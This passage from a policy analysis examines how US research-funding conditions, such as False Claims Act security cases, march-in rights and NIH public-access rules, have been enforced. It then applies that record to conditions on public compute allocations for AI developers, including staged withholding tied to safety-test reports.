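The main legal risk of a dishonest score comes from the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Jenny (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, explained to Congress how the Justice Department applies it to research. The government has to show four things:

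- **A claim for money.** An application for a grant can count, as can a request to draw down funds.
- **Falsity.** The recipient certified that it met a requirement when it did not, or left out something important.
- **Materiality.** The breach was capable of influencing the agency's decision to pay.
- **Knowledge.** The recipient knew the truth or acted with reckless disregard for it. Negligence is not enough.

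The government can collect three times its damages, plus civil penalties. Damages are usually the difference between what it paid and what it would have paid if it had known about the breach. If an agency paid $1 million for a project but would have paid only $900,000 without the promised security, its damages are $100,000, and the university could owe $300,000 before penalties.

That calculation is often difficult in research cases because, as Jenny acknowledged, the government may have received the research it paid for. A university can argue that a good paper written on an unprotected laptop is worth as much as one written on a secure machine. The government answers that it bargained for security as well as results, and that nobody can be sure whether data has leaked from a poorly protected system.

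A private citizen can start a case by filing a sealed lawsuit on the government's behalf. The Justice Department then investigates and decides whether to take the case over. The whistleblower may receive 15% to 30% of whatever the government recovers, which is a powerful incentive for a university's own computer staff, who are usually best placed to detect a false security score.

### Penn State and Georgia Tech

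Both of the universities that have settled cybersecurity cases faced lawsuits from insiders.

| | Penn State | Georgia Tech |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | $1.25 million, October 2024 | $875,000, September 2025 |
| Contracts | 15 contracts or subcontracts involving the Defense Department or NASA | Air Force and DARPA contracts, mainly at one laboratory |
| Main false statement alleged | Dates for fixing known gaps in security | A score of 98 that matched no real system |
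| Whistleblowers | Former chief information officer of the Applied Research Laboratory | Two former members of the cybersecurity team |
| Whistleblowers' share | $250,000 (20%) | $201,250 (23%) |

Penn State had told the Defense Department that it had not met every control. According to the Justice Department's *The Pennsylvania State University Agrees to Pay $1.25M*, the university allegedly misrepresented when it would put the missing controls in place and failed to pursue its plans for doing so. The government also alleged that the university used an outside cloud service that did not meet the department's requirements for some contracts. The alleged failures ran from 2018 to 2023.

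Penn State said that it settled to avoid a costly distraction and that settling was not an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Penn State to Pay $1.25M to Settle Claims*. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *Allegations of a Litany of Lyin'* (2024) that the agreement, unlike nearly all earlier ones of its kind, did not mention restitution. The firm suggests that the government may have struggled to prove damages because there had been no known break-in.

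The allegations against Georgia Tech were more striking, partly because they centered on Astrolavos, a laboratory that did research on cyber defense. According to the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*, the laboratory had no security plan until at least February 2020 and failed to install, update or run antivirus software on its computers and networks until December 2021. In December 2020 the university submitted a score of 98 for the whole campus. The government alleged that the score was false because Georgia Tech had no campus-wide computer system, and that the score described a "fictitious" environment in which nobody would handle defense information.

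Georgia Tech rejected this account throughout. Earlier in the case, it argued that the laboratory was doing fundamental research, which the security rules did not cover. If so, the missing software was poor practice but not a breach. After the settlement, the university told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the government had mischaracterized its commitment to security and that it was glad to avoid further litigation (*Georgia Tech settles federal lawsuit after alleged cybersecurity violations*, 2025). In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*, Georgia Tech's research corporation "strictly denies" the allegations. No court decided whether the rules applied or whether the score was false.

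The whistleblowers had also alleged a much larger problem, saying that Georgia Tech had failed to put the required controls in place and had "hundreds of contracts" with the Defense Department. The Justice Department concentrated on one laboratory, according to Arnold & Porter's *School's Back in Session* (2025). The department may have found the wider claims weak or preferred a case it could prove. Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech 'Worked Hard to Educate' DOJ* (2025) describes the final sum as much smaller than expected.

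Georgia Tech paid $875,000, twice the $437,500 that the agreement classes as restitution and less than the triple damages the law allows. The total cost to the university was higher because the lawsuit had lasted more than three years and Georgia Tech cannot charge its legal costs in the case to federal contracts. The whistleblowers could also still ask for their legal fees.

Universities are a small part of the government's campaign. Jenny counted 15 cybersecurity settlements in five years, worth more than $73.5 million, and said that two cases involved universities or other research institutions. Penn State and Georgia Tech paid an average of about $1.1 million. If both settlements are among the 15, the other 13 averaged about $5.5 million. The difference may reflect the size of the contracts more than how seriously the department takes universities. The totals also leave out investigations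 that are still secret.

The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which it began applying to new contracts in November 2025, will make it harder to submit an invented score. It keeps the existing controls but requires contractors to show that they meet them before winning an award. Depending on how sensitive the information is, a contractor must assess itself or pass an outside assessment, and a senior official must confirm each year that it still complies. An outside assessor would presumably notice if the system described in a score did not exist. The annual confirmations will also give the government and whistleblowers more statements to challenge if they prove false.

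### Undisclosed foreign support

Funders also require researchers to disclose support from foreign governments, and these cases have cost research institutions more than cybersecurity cases have. In the largest recent university settlement, Ohio State agreed in August 2026 to pay $2.1 million over NASA and NSF grants that had supported the laboratory of climate scientist C.K. Shum. The government alleged that Shum had positions at Chinese institutions and had joined a Chinese recruitment program for foreign experts, and that members of his laboratory also had Chinese ties. NASA's rules are especially strict because Congress bars the agency's grant recipients from using the money to work with China or Chinese-owned companies.

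According to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*, Shum had reported his Chinese positions to his department at Ohio State every year since at least 2014, but the university did not pass the information on. It learned of the recruitment program in September 2019 and told the agencies in 2023, after an investigation. Ohio State denied the allegations. It told Higher Ed Dive that it had reported the matter voluntarily and had since dismissed Shum.

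Ohio State had to make a large payment despite its self-disclosure. It had returned about $215,000 toward the grants in January 2024, and the final settlement was nearly ten times that amount. The four-year wait may have hurt its case, and the sums at stake were far larger than the value of the fruit flies in the Indiana case. The government classed the whole payment as restitution and settled only claims for ordinary fraud, breach of contract and similar wrongs. It kept the right to sue under the False Claims Act, which was Ohio State's most serious legal risk.

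Other institutions have paid over similar allegations. Stanford agreed to pay $1.9 million over foreign support for 12 faculty members (Justice Department, *Stanford University Agrees to Pay $1.9 Million*). The Research Foundation paid $313,574 in a case about one scientist at the University at Albany (Justice Department, *Research Foundation Pays $313,574*). Ohio State had itself paid $875,689 in an earlier case about a different professor (Justice Department, *Ohio State University Pays Over $875,000 to Resolve Allegations*). Jenny described a $7.6 million settlement in which a hospital had failed to tell NIH about a researcher's foreign support. The five cases total about $12.8 million.

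### Enforcement beyond the funding agency

A handful of convictions and settlements in nearly twenty years is very few for a university research system to which the federal government committed about $33 billion in fiscal year 2017 alone. A university deciding how much to spend on compliance therefore faces a small chance of a penalty, though the low number of penalties is not evidence of high compliance.

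The chance of enforcement is still not negligible, and it depends less on the funder than in the other cases. NIH could reject every march-in petition on a drug developed with its money, and nobody else could march in. The Air Force had no such control over Roth's case once federal prosecutors took it up. A funding agency that wants to protect a valued laboratory cannot stop a computer administrator from filing a lawsuit that could bring the administrator hundreds of thousands of dollars.

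Liability can also fall on the person responsible, whereas withholding a grant payment may hurt the university and everyone in the laboratory for one scientist's neglect. Roth and Soong went to prison. The Georgia Tech and Ohio State agreements left the government free to pursue individuals and preserved each agency's right to bar the universities from future awards.

The funding agency still has some influence. Jenny told Congress that undisclosed foreign support could lead to a False Claims Act case "provided the agency confirms that compliance was material" to the grant. An agency that had known about a breach for years and kept paying would struggle to confirm this convincingly, and the university's lawyers would probably raise the point. Agencies that don't enforce their own conditions can therefore weaken cases that whistleblowers and prosecutors bring later.

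## Why some conditions were enforced and others were not

Some conditions were enforced much more often than others, and the severity of the penalty does not explain the difference. The table compares seven conditions on the features most likely to affect enforcement.

| Condition | Who checks | How visible a breach is | Does the recipient still need the funder? | Sanction | Who can start enforcement | Result |
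|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March-in right | Nobody routinely; agencies rely on petitions and the press | Prices are public, but efforts to develop an invention mostly are not | The university does; the company selling the product may not | Very large: loss of exclusive rights | The funding agency | About a dozen requests, no march-in |
| Invention reporting | The agency, using recipients' own reports | Low: key dates are in the university's files | Usually | Very large: loss of the patent | The funding agency | One patent lost in a 2004 court case; no known transfer from Harvard |
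| Pricing clause, 1989–95 | NIH, by asking for documents | Low: the clause did not define a reasonable price | Only until it has its license | No stated penalty | NIH | No known use |
| Public access to papers | NIH software and universities | High: the paper has no archive number | Yes, while instalments remain | Small: a delayed payment | NIH, through an automatic warning | Compliance up from 75% to 82% |
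| Limits on use of genomic data | NIH committees, using reports from users | Low, unless the user publishes | Only while the user wants more data | Moderate: usually one to six months without access | NIH | Suspensions in 14 of 17 clear breaches by users |
| Export controls | Mainly universities' own export officers | Low | Makes little difference | Up to very large: fines or prison | Federal prosecutors and the licensing departments | At least two prison sentences |
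| Computer security in defense contracts | Contractors, who score themselves | High to computer staff, low to everyone else | Makes little difference | Large: up to three times the damages | Whistleblowers and the Justice Department | Two university settlements, $2.1 million in total |

NIH made delaying an instalment a routine penalty, although losing a patent would harm a university or company far more than a late instalment harms a laboratory. Where conditions have a real record of enforcement, either the agency could notice breaches and impose the penalty with little effort, or someone outside the agency could act.

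Seven cases are too few to show which feature matters most, especially since several features vary together. The best comparison is within NIH, which can withhold the same instalment over a missing paper or a missing data set. It routinely holds awards over missing papers, but a 2013 survey found that scientists who broke data-sharing policies faced few sanctions. The agency, the recipients and the available penalty are much the same for both, so the most likely explanation is that a computer can spot a missing paper.

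### Four explanations for an unused power

An agency may leave a power unused for at least four reasons, which have different implications:

- The threat works. If so, recipients should give way when the agency seems likely to act, and stop giving way once it has shown that it won't.
- The power is too slow or costly to use. Officials should then turn down even strong cases, and use quicker powers more often.
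- The agency shares the recipient's aims. Enforcers with no stake in the research should then punish breaches that the funding agency tolerates.
- The ground for using the power rarely arises. A proper search should then find few breaches.

Threats change behavior when recipients believe them. Authors approved about twice the usual number of manuscripts in May 2013, before NIH had delayed any payments. The evidence on march-in is more mixed. Abbott offered federal programs a lower price for Norvir while a petition was pending, but Astellas made no known concession in seven years of petitions over Xtandi. The threat may have lost credibility after repeated refusals, or the difference may lie in the companies themselves.

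Slow procedure does not seem to be the main obstacle to enforcement, though it is a problem for march-in rights. HHS gave it as one reason for rejecting the last Xtandi petition, but it was not NIH's reason for refusing the first, when the patents had more than ten years left. Agencies can take title to an unreported invention much more quickly, because they only have to ask for it in writing. If slow procedure were the main obstacle, we would expect them to have used that power often. Few cases are public, although quiet transfers would leave little trace.

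The idea that agencies share their recipients' aims fits more of the cases. NIH's director dropped the pricing clause partly because enforcing it would distract the agency from research. Prosecutors and whistleblowers, who had no stake in a laboratory's publications, brought the export and computer security cases. NIH's treatment of genomic data fits less well, because the agency suspended most of the scientists who clearly broke the terms. It may have done so because volunteers will not give their DNA to an agency that tolerates misuse. That is plausible, but one could explain almost any decision by saying that it served some aim of the agency.

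NIH does not read the law as making a high price grounds for a march-in, and on that reading there have been few good cases. If a high price does count, there may have been many, though few would have involved a drug that a march-in could open to competitors. A shortage of cases cannot explain the weak enforcement of invention reporting, because auditors have been finding faulty reports for decades.

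The evidence cannot settle why agencies have never marched in, because all four explanations are consistent with that fact. NIH's narrow reading of the statute is the most direct reason for its refusals in the pricing cases, but the record doesn't show whether NIH held that view on legal grounds alone or also to protect its partnerships with industry. A log of negotiations in which officials mentioned march-in would help test whether the threat works. A search for funded inventions that nobody is developing would show how often the non-use ground arises.

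### A simple condition for deterrence

A standard way to think about deterrence is to compare what a recipient saves by breaking a condition with what it can expect to lose. A recipient that cares only about money will comply when

C < p × L

where C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that the government both detects the breach and punishes it, and L is the loss if it does.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose depositing a paper takes $50 worth of a scientist's time, and a late instalment would cost the laboratory $2,000 in temporary borrowing and disruption. Suppose also that cutting a drug's price enough to satisfy an agency would cost a company $200 million in profit over the life of the patent, and a march-in would cost it $1 billion.

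| | Delayed instalment | March-in |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying (C) | $50 | $200 million |
| Chance of detection and punishment (p) | 95% | 0.1% |
| Loss if punished (L) | $2,000 | $1 billion |
| Expected loss (p × L) | $1,900 | $1 million |
| Does the recipient comply? | Yes | No |
| Chance above which complying pays | 2.5% | 20% |

The scientist would comply even if NIH noticed only one missing paper in 30. The company could lose 500,000 times as much as the laboratory, but it would not comply until a march-in became 200 times as likely.

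A more profitable drug would not make the threat stronger. If the drug's profits doubled, a price cut and a march-in would both cost the company twice as much, so it would still comply only if the chance of a march-in were above 20%. Delay weakens the threat. If the proceedings used up half the patent's remaining life, the loss would fall to $500 million and the company would hold out until the chance reached 40%. It could also wait to cut the price until the agency opened a proceeding.

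The condition leaves out a good deal, including habit and reputation. Researchers who told interviewers that depositing papers was "second nature" would probably continue for a while if NIH stopped checking. One could count bad publicity as part of L, but a company can suffer it even when the agency rejects the petition, as Abbott did.

Awareness also matters, because a penalty cannot influence someone who has never heard of the rule. In the early survey of NIH-funded authors, only 18% knew much about the public access policy. NIH's warnings informed researchers as well as making them worry about money, so some of the improvement after 2013 may have come from the information rather than the threat.

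The most awkward omission from this explanation is honest mistakes. Indiana University presumably did not compare the cost of an export license with the likely fine before it mailed harmless fruit flies abroad. Heavier penalties may persuade universities to check more carefully, but they also give people a reason to hide the mistakes they find. If NIH doubled the length of its suspensions and users then reported half as many of their own breaches, the expected penalty would stay about the same and NIH would know less about what was happening to its data.

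### Why agencies hesitate to cut off money

The formula treats the chance of punishment as given, but officials decide whether to punish, and they have reasons not to. The main study of those reasons is *Agency Enforcement of Spending Clause Statutes*, by the law professor Eloise Pasachoff (2014). She wrote about grants to state and local governments, which receive about 80% of federal grants, so her argument applies to research only by analogy. She quotes the political scientist V. O. Key, who had already observed in 1937 that agencies rarely used the "formidable weapon" of withholding grants.

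Pasachoff sets out four common arguments against cutting off funds, and rejects them all.

Critics say that cutting off a grant hurts the people it is meant to help. In research, patients in a clinical trial could suffer because their university was late with its paperwork. Pasachoff answers that an agency can often withhold just part of a grant, and only until the recipient complies. Pasachoff also argues that the beneficiaries may be better off in the long run if the program starts following its own rules.

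Another argument is that the federal government should respect the states' independence. Pasachoff thinks it is more respectful to hold states to agreements they chose to make. This debate matters less for research grants because most of the conditions in these cases apply to both private and public universities.

The argument about motivation is the most relevant to research. Grant offices exist to give money away, their staff see recipients as partners in a common cause, and some hope to work for them later. Ending a grant can also end the agency's influence over the program. Pasachoff replies that some offices within agencies, such as inspectors general and civil rights offices, exist to enforce rules, and that even grant offices routinely enforce financial rules, which auditors check. She adds that an agency's influence may be greatest just after it has shown that it will withhold money.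 No enforcement body has enough staff to pursue every breach, but agencies could choose cases strategically or at random.

Finally, critics expect politicians to protect recipients in their home states. Pasachoff agrees that they often try, but points out that a senator may be happy to see the state's government embarrassed if the other party runs it. She also expects Congress to object less when an agency withholds a short project grant than when it threatens a permanent program. Most research grants are short project grants, so they should be among the easier ones to cut.

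Her best evidence that the threat works is the desegregation of Southern schools in the late 1960s. She cites a study that found school districts responded to the financial pressure "in a historically meaningful way". *The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions* (2026) likewise credits conditions on Medicare and Medicaid money with helping to desegregate Southern hospitals. Both successes had strong support from Washington, and the schools were also under pressure from federal courts, so they don't show that a cut-off would work as well over a late invention report.

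Pasachoff accepts that agencies may cut off money for some breaches, to get the recipient to comply and to show other recipients that the agency is serious. She would consider a cut-off when a recipient persistently runs a program badly, disputes what the rules require, or refuses to follow them because it disagrees with the policy. She would not use one for simple administrative muddle, a single dishonest employee, or a recipient making an honest effort to meet a difficult condition.

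Several research cases fit this scheme. NIH barred Bryan Pesta from its data without barring his whole university, and it declined to march in on Fabrazyme while Genzyme was working to end the shortage. The Army took a patent over a missing form, which looks disproportionate by the same standard. NIH's delayed payments are a partial exception, because a missing manuscript is often the kind of administrative lapse for which Pasachoff would try milder remedies first. The delays still seem to have helped, probably because they were easy to end.

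Her article is mostly argument, and she acknowledges that nobody knows how much noncompliance there is. She proposed that OMB link evaluations of recipients' performance to USAspending.gov, the public database of federal spending, so that outsiders could press agencies to act. NIH could have done something similar by publishing the number of awards it delayed.

The Yale Journal on Regulation blog post *Pasachoff on Agency Defunding of Federal Grantees (AdLaw Bridge Series)* welcomed Pasachoff's article and noted how little theory there was about such a common government practice. More recent work addresses the opposite problem, that presidents will use federal money too aggressively. Hills (2026), in *Ending the "Woke" Wars*, argues that President Trump's orders against "illegal DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion programs) are vague and burden free expression but have precedents, including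 President Nixon's affirmative action mandate for federal contractors. Vague conditions complicate the case for withholding money more readily, because a university that can't tell what a condition forbids may give up lawful work to be safe.

### The terminations since 2025

The Trump administration has shown how quickly agencies can end grants when political leaders want them to. In February 2025 the President gave agencies 30 days to review their existing grants and contracts. Plaintiffs in a case before the Southern District of New York (2026) alleged that more than 1,400 recipients of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) got nearly identical termination notices between April 1 and April 3. According to a court order in *Thakur v. Trump* (2025), researchers at the University of California lost over $324 million when several agencies ended grants by form letter. In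 *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026), the Los Angeles news outlet LAist put the loss at roughly $1 billion, perhaps because the lawsuit had grown to cover more agencies.

This speed suggests that agencies do have the capacity to cut off funds. But the agencies were fast because they did not examine what each recipient had done. In its letter, the National Science Foundation said only that the grants did not match its current priorities. An official who wants to end a grant for a breach has to find the breach, gather evidence and consider whether extra conditions would fix it. The terminations therefore show that political direction can overcome an agency's sympathy for its recipients, but not that agencies would act as quickly against recipients who broke the rules.

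They also served neither of the purposes that Pasachoff accepts. A scientist whose project no longer matched the administration's priorities had not broken any condition, so could do nothing to comply. Other scientists may have learned to avoid certain subjects, which is different from learning to keep the terms of a grant.

Many recipients sued, and *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) observes that the volume of cases has led lower courts to abandon their usual hands-off approach to federal spending. In June 2025 a judge declared hundreds of NIH's grant terminations "void and illegal", as Waldman (2025) reported in *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*. The Supreme Court then sent the demands for money to the claims court. Chief Justice Roberts objected that a court that could strike down NIH's directives could also undo the terminations based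 on them, and Justice Jackson called the route left to the researchers "likely futile", according to Higher Ed Dive. The two sides later settled, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the government agreed to give some of the plaintiffs' applications its normal review without applying the disputed guidance.

In *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), the University of California case, the Ninth Circuit ruled against researchers who complained that the form letters gave no proper explanation, because their claim probably belonged in the claims court. It ruled for researchers whose grants the agencies had ended because they expressed views about diversity, since this probably violated the First Amendment. An agency that gives no real reason may therefore be harder to challenge in a district court than one that gives an unconstitutional reason. The Supreme Court declined the government's appeal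 without an opinion or a noted dissent, according to The Dispute Index. The Ninth Circuit's ruling is preliminary, so the government could appeal again after a final judgment.

The July 2026 decision in Massachusetts, *State of New Jersey v. United States Office of Management and Budget* (Talwani, 2026), went further, holding that agencies may not end a grant over priorities they adopt after awarding it. Twenty states and other plaintiffs, with at least 1,180 active grants worth more than $5.3 billion, had kept their case out of the claims court by asking about future terminations. Judge Talwani reasoned that the rules require an agency to state its priorities when it invites applications, which would be pointless if the agency could change them at any time. The government's reading would also let an agency treat a compliant recipient worse than one in breach, because the agency would have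 to consider milder conditions first only for the recipient in breach.

Talwani also relied on the Spending Clause's requirement of clear notice. Her ruling still lets agencies set new priorities for new grants. She later refused to suspend the ruling and criticized the government for deliberately slowing the case, according to Law360's *Mass. Judge Nixes Feds' Bid To Stay Grant Termination Ruling*.

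OMB's proposed grant rules could reduce the effect of her decision on later awards. *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion*, a law firm's analysis, explains that OMB modeled the new termination power on "termination for convenience", which lets the government end an ordinary purchasing contract when it no longer wants the work. This fits the administration's position, quoted by Woolhandler, that it was acting as a contractor "managing who it does business with".

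A New York judge ordered NEH to reinstate more than 1,400 grants in May 2026, according to the law firm Feldesman (2026). KUOW's *The Trump administration is finding new ways to withhold federal funding* reports that scientists regained billions of dollars in 2026, but that watchdogs say the administration has found other ways to withhold money.

Terminations unrelated to conduct also weaken the incentive to comply, though perhaps less than one might expect. Suppose a university has a 10% chance of losing a grant whatever it does, and a breach carries a separate 50% chance of losing it. Complying then lowers the total risk from 55% to 10%, a reduction of 45 percentage points, compared with 50 if there were no unrelated risk. If the unrelated risk were 50%, complying would lower the total by only 25 points, and the threat of losing the grant would be half as effective as with no such risk.

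## How far the record carries over to computing power

A compute allocation is a grant of time on hardware the state owns or pays for. While the work is under way, the funder has more control than it would with a research grant, because whoever operates the machine meters every hour and can close an account the same day. That control ends when the developer copies the finished model to its own servers. The funder should therefore find it easier to enforce rules about conduct during an allocation than most conditions on research money, but no easier to enforce rules about what the developer does with the model afterwards.

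### Five conditions and their closest precedents

The predictions in this table, and the reasons for doubting them, are inferences from the American research record, not findings about AI developers.

| Condition | Closest precedent | Prediction | Main reason it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish results | NIH's public access rule | Most recipients comply if software can spot a missing item and further access depends on it | A company may never write the paper |
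| Limits on use | Terms for controlled-access genomic data | Few known violations, and short suspensions for most of them | The operator can watch the work, so it may catch far more than NIH does |
| Security and foreign-access rules | Export controls and defense security clauses | Recipients vouch for themselves; penalties are rare but large, and insiders or prosecutors start the cases | Free machine time may not support a fraud suit |
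| Safety testing before release | Invention reporting | Late or thin reports, and little enforcement | A release is public, so a missing report is easy to notice |
| Government right to use or license the model | The government's license and march-in right under the Bayh-Dole Act | The government almost never forces a license | A government that already holds a copy of the model can act much faster |

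Computing programs can check for reports as easily as NIH checks for papers. The NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* told project leaders to expect to send short updates after one and three months, submit a three-page final report, and make their results public. Officials can easily see whether a report has arrived. Missing results are harder to spot, because no database shows that a company trained a model and published nothing about it. INCITE, a Department of Energy (DOE) program that awards very large allocations at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories, partly addresses this problem. Under its policies, users may keep their results proprietary if they pay the full cost of the machine time (INCITE, 2024). A company that values its secrets more than free computing can then pay openly to keep them instead of breaking a promise to publish.

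Metering only partly helps to enforce limits on use, because it shows who used the machine, when and how much, but not why. A run that trains a medical model can look much like one that trains a hacking tool. To check what a run is for, the operator would have to inspect code or data, as NIH can on its monitored platform for genomic research, and companies would worry about their trade secrets.

Security rules may be harder to enforce when the state provides computing time instead of money. The settlements with Penn State and Georgia Tech rested on the False Claims Act, which covers requests for money or property, and a company would probably argue that free machine time is neither. A government could avoid that argument by writing a penalty into the agreement. Universities also worry that a project could lose the fundamental research exclusion from export controls if its laboratory accepted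 a government review of its papers, or a bar on foreign nationals, in return for computing time. Grants with those conditions carry the same risk. Public programs differ on who may have access. INCITE accepts researchers of any citizenship, whereas the National Laboratory of the Rockies bars certain countries.

A testing duty resembles invention reporting because it comes due when the work is finished and the recipient holds most of the information. It would also need to be precise. NIH's old pricing clause never defined a reasonable price, and a clause that called only for "adequate" testing would be similarly unclear. Officials would have to name the tests and the deadline, and state whether a developer must pass the tests or only report the results. A duty tied to release would not apply while a developer used a model internally, which could go on for months. The end of training is a better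 trigger because the operator can see when a training run ends.

Delay would weaken a right to license the model even more than it has weakened march-in rights. A drug patent can still be valuable after a year or two of deliberation, but a leading AI model may be out of date before the agency decides. The government could save time by requiring a copy of the model at the end of training, but it still might not own everything it needed. If the developer started from a model it had trained privately, the two sides could argue for a long time over which part the public had paid for. A similar problem can arise when a single product depends on patents from many owners.

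### Whether anything is left to withhold

Withholding computing power deters a breach only if the developer expects to lose more than it would spend on complying. That loss depends on how much of its allocation the developer has yet to use, so a duty that falls due late may be hard to enforce this way, even if it is well worded.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer receives machine time worth $40 million. Once it has trained its model, it must run safety tests that cost $3 million and report the results. The operator has a 90% chance of noticing a missing report and withholding any machine time that is left. On one schedule, the developer gets the whole allocation at once and uses it in the first quarter. On the other, the operator releases $10 million of machine time each quarter and training takes the full year.

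| End of quarter | Left to withhold if given at once | Left to withhold if given in four parts | Expected loss from a breach, four parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | $30 million | $27 million |
| Second | $0 | $20 million | $18 million |
| Third | $0 | $10 million | $9 million |
| Fourth | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The four-part schedule works well for duties that come due during the year. If the $3 million duty were a security check in June, skipping it would mean an expected loss of $18 million. But for safety tests due after training, the schedule works no better than providing everything in January, because by then the developer has used the fourth part.

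The operator can fix this by withholding the last part until the test report arrives. Training would have to fit into the first three parts, and the developer would use the fourth to adapt the model or run it for customers. The expected loss from skipping the tests would then be $9 million, three times their cost. Withholding anything above $3.3 million, or about 8% of the allocation, would be enough to make skipping the tests cost more than running them.

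That result depends heavily on the developer's alternatives. If a large company could do the last quarter's work on its own idle hardware for $2 million, losing the public allocation would cost it only that much. Its expected loss would be $1.8 million, and it would skip the tests. The cost of complying matters too. If testing delayed a launch and cost $20 million in sales, complying would cost $23 million, and the operator would have to hold back nearly two-thirds of the allocation. Withholding therefore works best when the duty costs little and the developer needs the public machine. It works least well against a rich company in a hurry, which may be the developer whose model officials most want to test.

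Staging also slows down recipients that comply. The developer in the example needs a year to train a model that it could have trained in three months, and competitors could get ahead in that time. A funder can avoid this delay by making the next allocation depend on compliance with the conditions of the last one. A laboratory with an even chance of another $40 million allocation still has an expected $20 million to lose when it finishes its current project, so it would comply, but a company that never plans to apply again would not.

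At least one large European Union award had the same weakness as the example. In the EU's Large AI Grand Challenge, four start-ups shared €1 million and 8 million hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that train most AI models). The winners had 12 months to develop their models and then had to release them for non-commercial use or publish their findings, according to LUMI, one of the two supercomputers involved. Each model also had to have at least 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service. The organizers could easily check a model's size, but the winners did not have to share anything until after their machine time had ended.

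In June 2026 the European Commission made a larger award, choosing a group led by the Italian company Domyn to build a model with more than 400 billion parameters, covering all 24 official EU languages. The model will be openly available, according to the Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). If the organizers withhold some of the computing until the model is public, they will have more influence before its release than after it.

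### What operators of public computers already enforce

Operators already enforce reporting duties much as NIH enforces public access. Under the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Quarterly and Year-End Reporting*, users on a large project can no longer run jobs when a quarterly report is more than 30 days late, and they lose their accounts after 90 days. The facility lifts the penalties within three business days of receiving the report. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Project Reporting Policy*, archived in 2013, set nearly identical penalties, so the approach has lasted more than a decade.

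Argonne can also penalize a late final report, whereas NIH has no instalment left to withhold in a grant's last year. Under the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), another DOE allocation program, a final report more than 15 days late blocks any new ALCC project with the same leaders. EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing body, goes further. According to a guide on the University of Stuttgart's *EuroHPC* pages, failing to submit a final report may disqualify future proposals from any member of the research group. That gives colleagues a reason to press whoever is late, though it is harsh on those who had no part in the delay.

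These penalties are light, easy to lift and simple to apply, so the NIH record suggests they should work well. But Argonne doesn't report on its page how often the facility has used them, and without that number or a count of late reports, nobody outside can calculate a compliance rate. The duties are also modest. EuroHPC JU, whose AI Factories give companies and scientists access to computers suited to AI, lists three general commitments for users: acknowledging the resources in publications, contributing to public events and submitting a report. Compliance with such duties is little evidence of whether users would comply with a test that could delay a product.

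A Bitcoin case shows how operators handle deliberate misuse. Staff at an NSF-funded supercomputing center noticed that one user's account had an open connection to a site outside the United States. They cut the connection and asked for an explanation. The user said it was research, but the center found that he was mining Bitcoin and alerted the other NSF centers, one of which discovered more mining. According to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Closeout Memorandum* (2021), he had used more than $152,000 worth of computing to produce about 78 bitcoins. insideHPC's *Researcher Suspended for Mining Bitcoins with NSF-Funded Supercomputer* (2014) reports that NSF told Congress about the case in March 2014.

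Both centers froze the accounts of the user and his whole research group. The formal penalties took longer and were milder. The inspector general did not find enough evidence of unauthorized access for a prosecution, but recommended that NSF debar the user and recover the costs. NSF proposed debarment but settled for a voluntary exclusion and community service. The memorandum mentions no repayment.

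The case supports the prediction that operators will catch some misuse that a grant agency would miss. NIH learned of Bryan Pesta's misuse of genomic data from a published paper, whereas the computing center noticed a suspicious connection while the jobs were running. The center was alerted by the connection rather than by the purpose of the jobs, so a user who trained an unapproved model on an account that normally trained models would be much harder to spot.

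Operators can act faster than grant agencies partly because they give users fewer protections. New York's Empire AI may suspend or end a user's access at any time without notice, while a grant recipient has a right to object. Argonne allows an appeal to the facility's director. Speed is useful when someone is stealing machine time. But a government that can cut off a developer without giving reasons could use that power as leverage, as the Commerce Department appears to have used its patent powers against Harvard. Clear rules for when access can be cut off, along with a quick appeal, would reduce that risk without slowing operators much.

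Operators also take back machine time that projects leave unused. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*, an ALCC project that has used less than 25% of its hours by March 1, 2027 will lose half of its unused balance. A project with 1 million hours that had used 200,000 would lose 400,000. INCITE's reductions are more flexible, because the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Pullback Policy* sets maximum amounts and leaves each decision to a discussion with the project's leader.

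These reductions show that an operator can withhold computing on a fixed schedule, but they respond to slow use rather than bad conduct. They could even undermine a testing requirement, because a developer that paused for two months to examine a half-trained model might lose computing hours it would have kept by continuing to train. ALCC lets project leaders ask for an exemption, and a funder that required tests should probably grant one automatically.

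Another advantage INCITE has over most grant agencies is its long queue of applicants. Historically, only the top quarter to a third of new proposals have won awards. When a project fails, the program can give its hours to another applicant, so officials have less reason to tolerate poor performance. The program has declined to renew some multiyear projects because they changed scope or made too little progress.

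### South Korea's national model competition

South Korea has tried something close to a staged allocation with a technical condition. Its science ministry chose five teams to develop national AI models, gave them support that included GPUs and data, and planned to drop teams at successive evaluations. It eliminated two teams in January 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Naver Cloud, part of a large Korean internet company, led one of them.

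Naver Cloud had passed the performance tests but fell short on independence, according to Digital Today. The project required teams to design and train their models from scratch. An official quoted by The Asia Business Daily said teams could use open-source designs if they cleared the weights (the values a model learns in training) and retrained with their own data. He said Naver Cloud had used existing weights unchanged and, as far as he knew, had not asked beforehand whether this was allowed. The government said its guidelines and information sessions had explained the requirement.

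This is encouraging for anyone who wants to attach technical conditions to computing power. The ministry applied its rule to a prominent company whose model performed well, while it still had later stages of support to withhold. The reused weights were in the model, so the evidence did not depend only on the company's records. A safety test would share that advantage if outsiders could reproduce its results.

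The aftermath is less encouraging. The ministry had planned to drop one team and keep four, but two were eliminated, so it reopened a place and invited the eliminated teams to compete for it. Digital Today reports that Naver Cloud declined, saying it was not considering a second attempt. Losing the support probably did not threaten the company's business, or it would have tried again.

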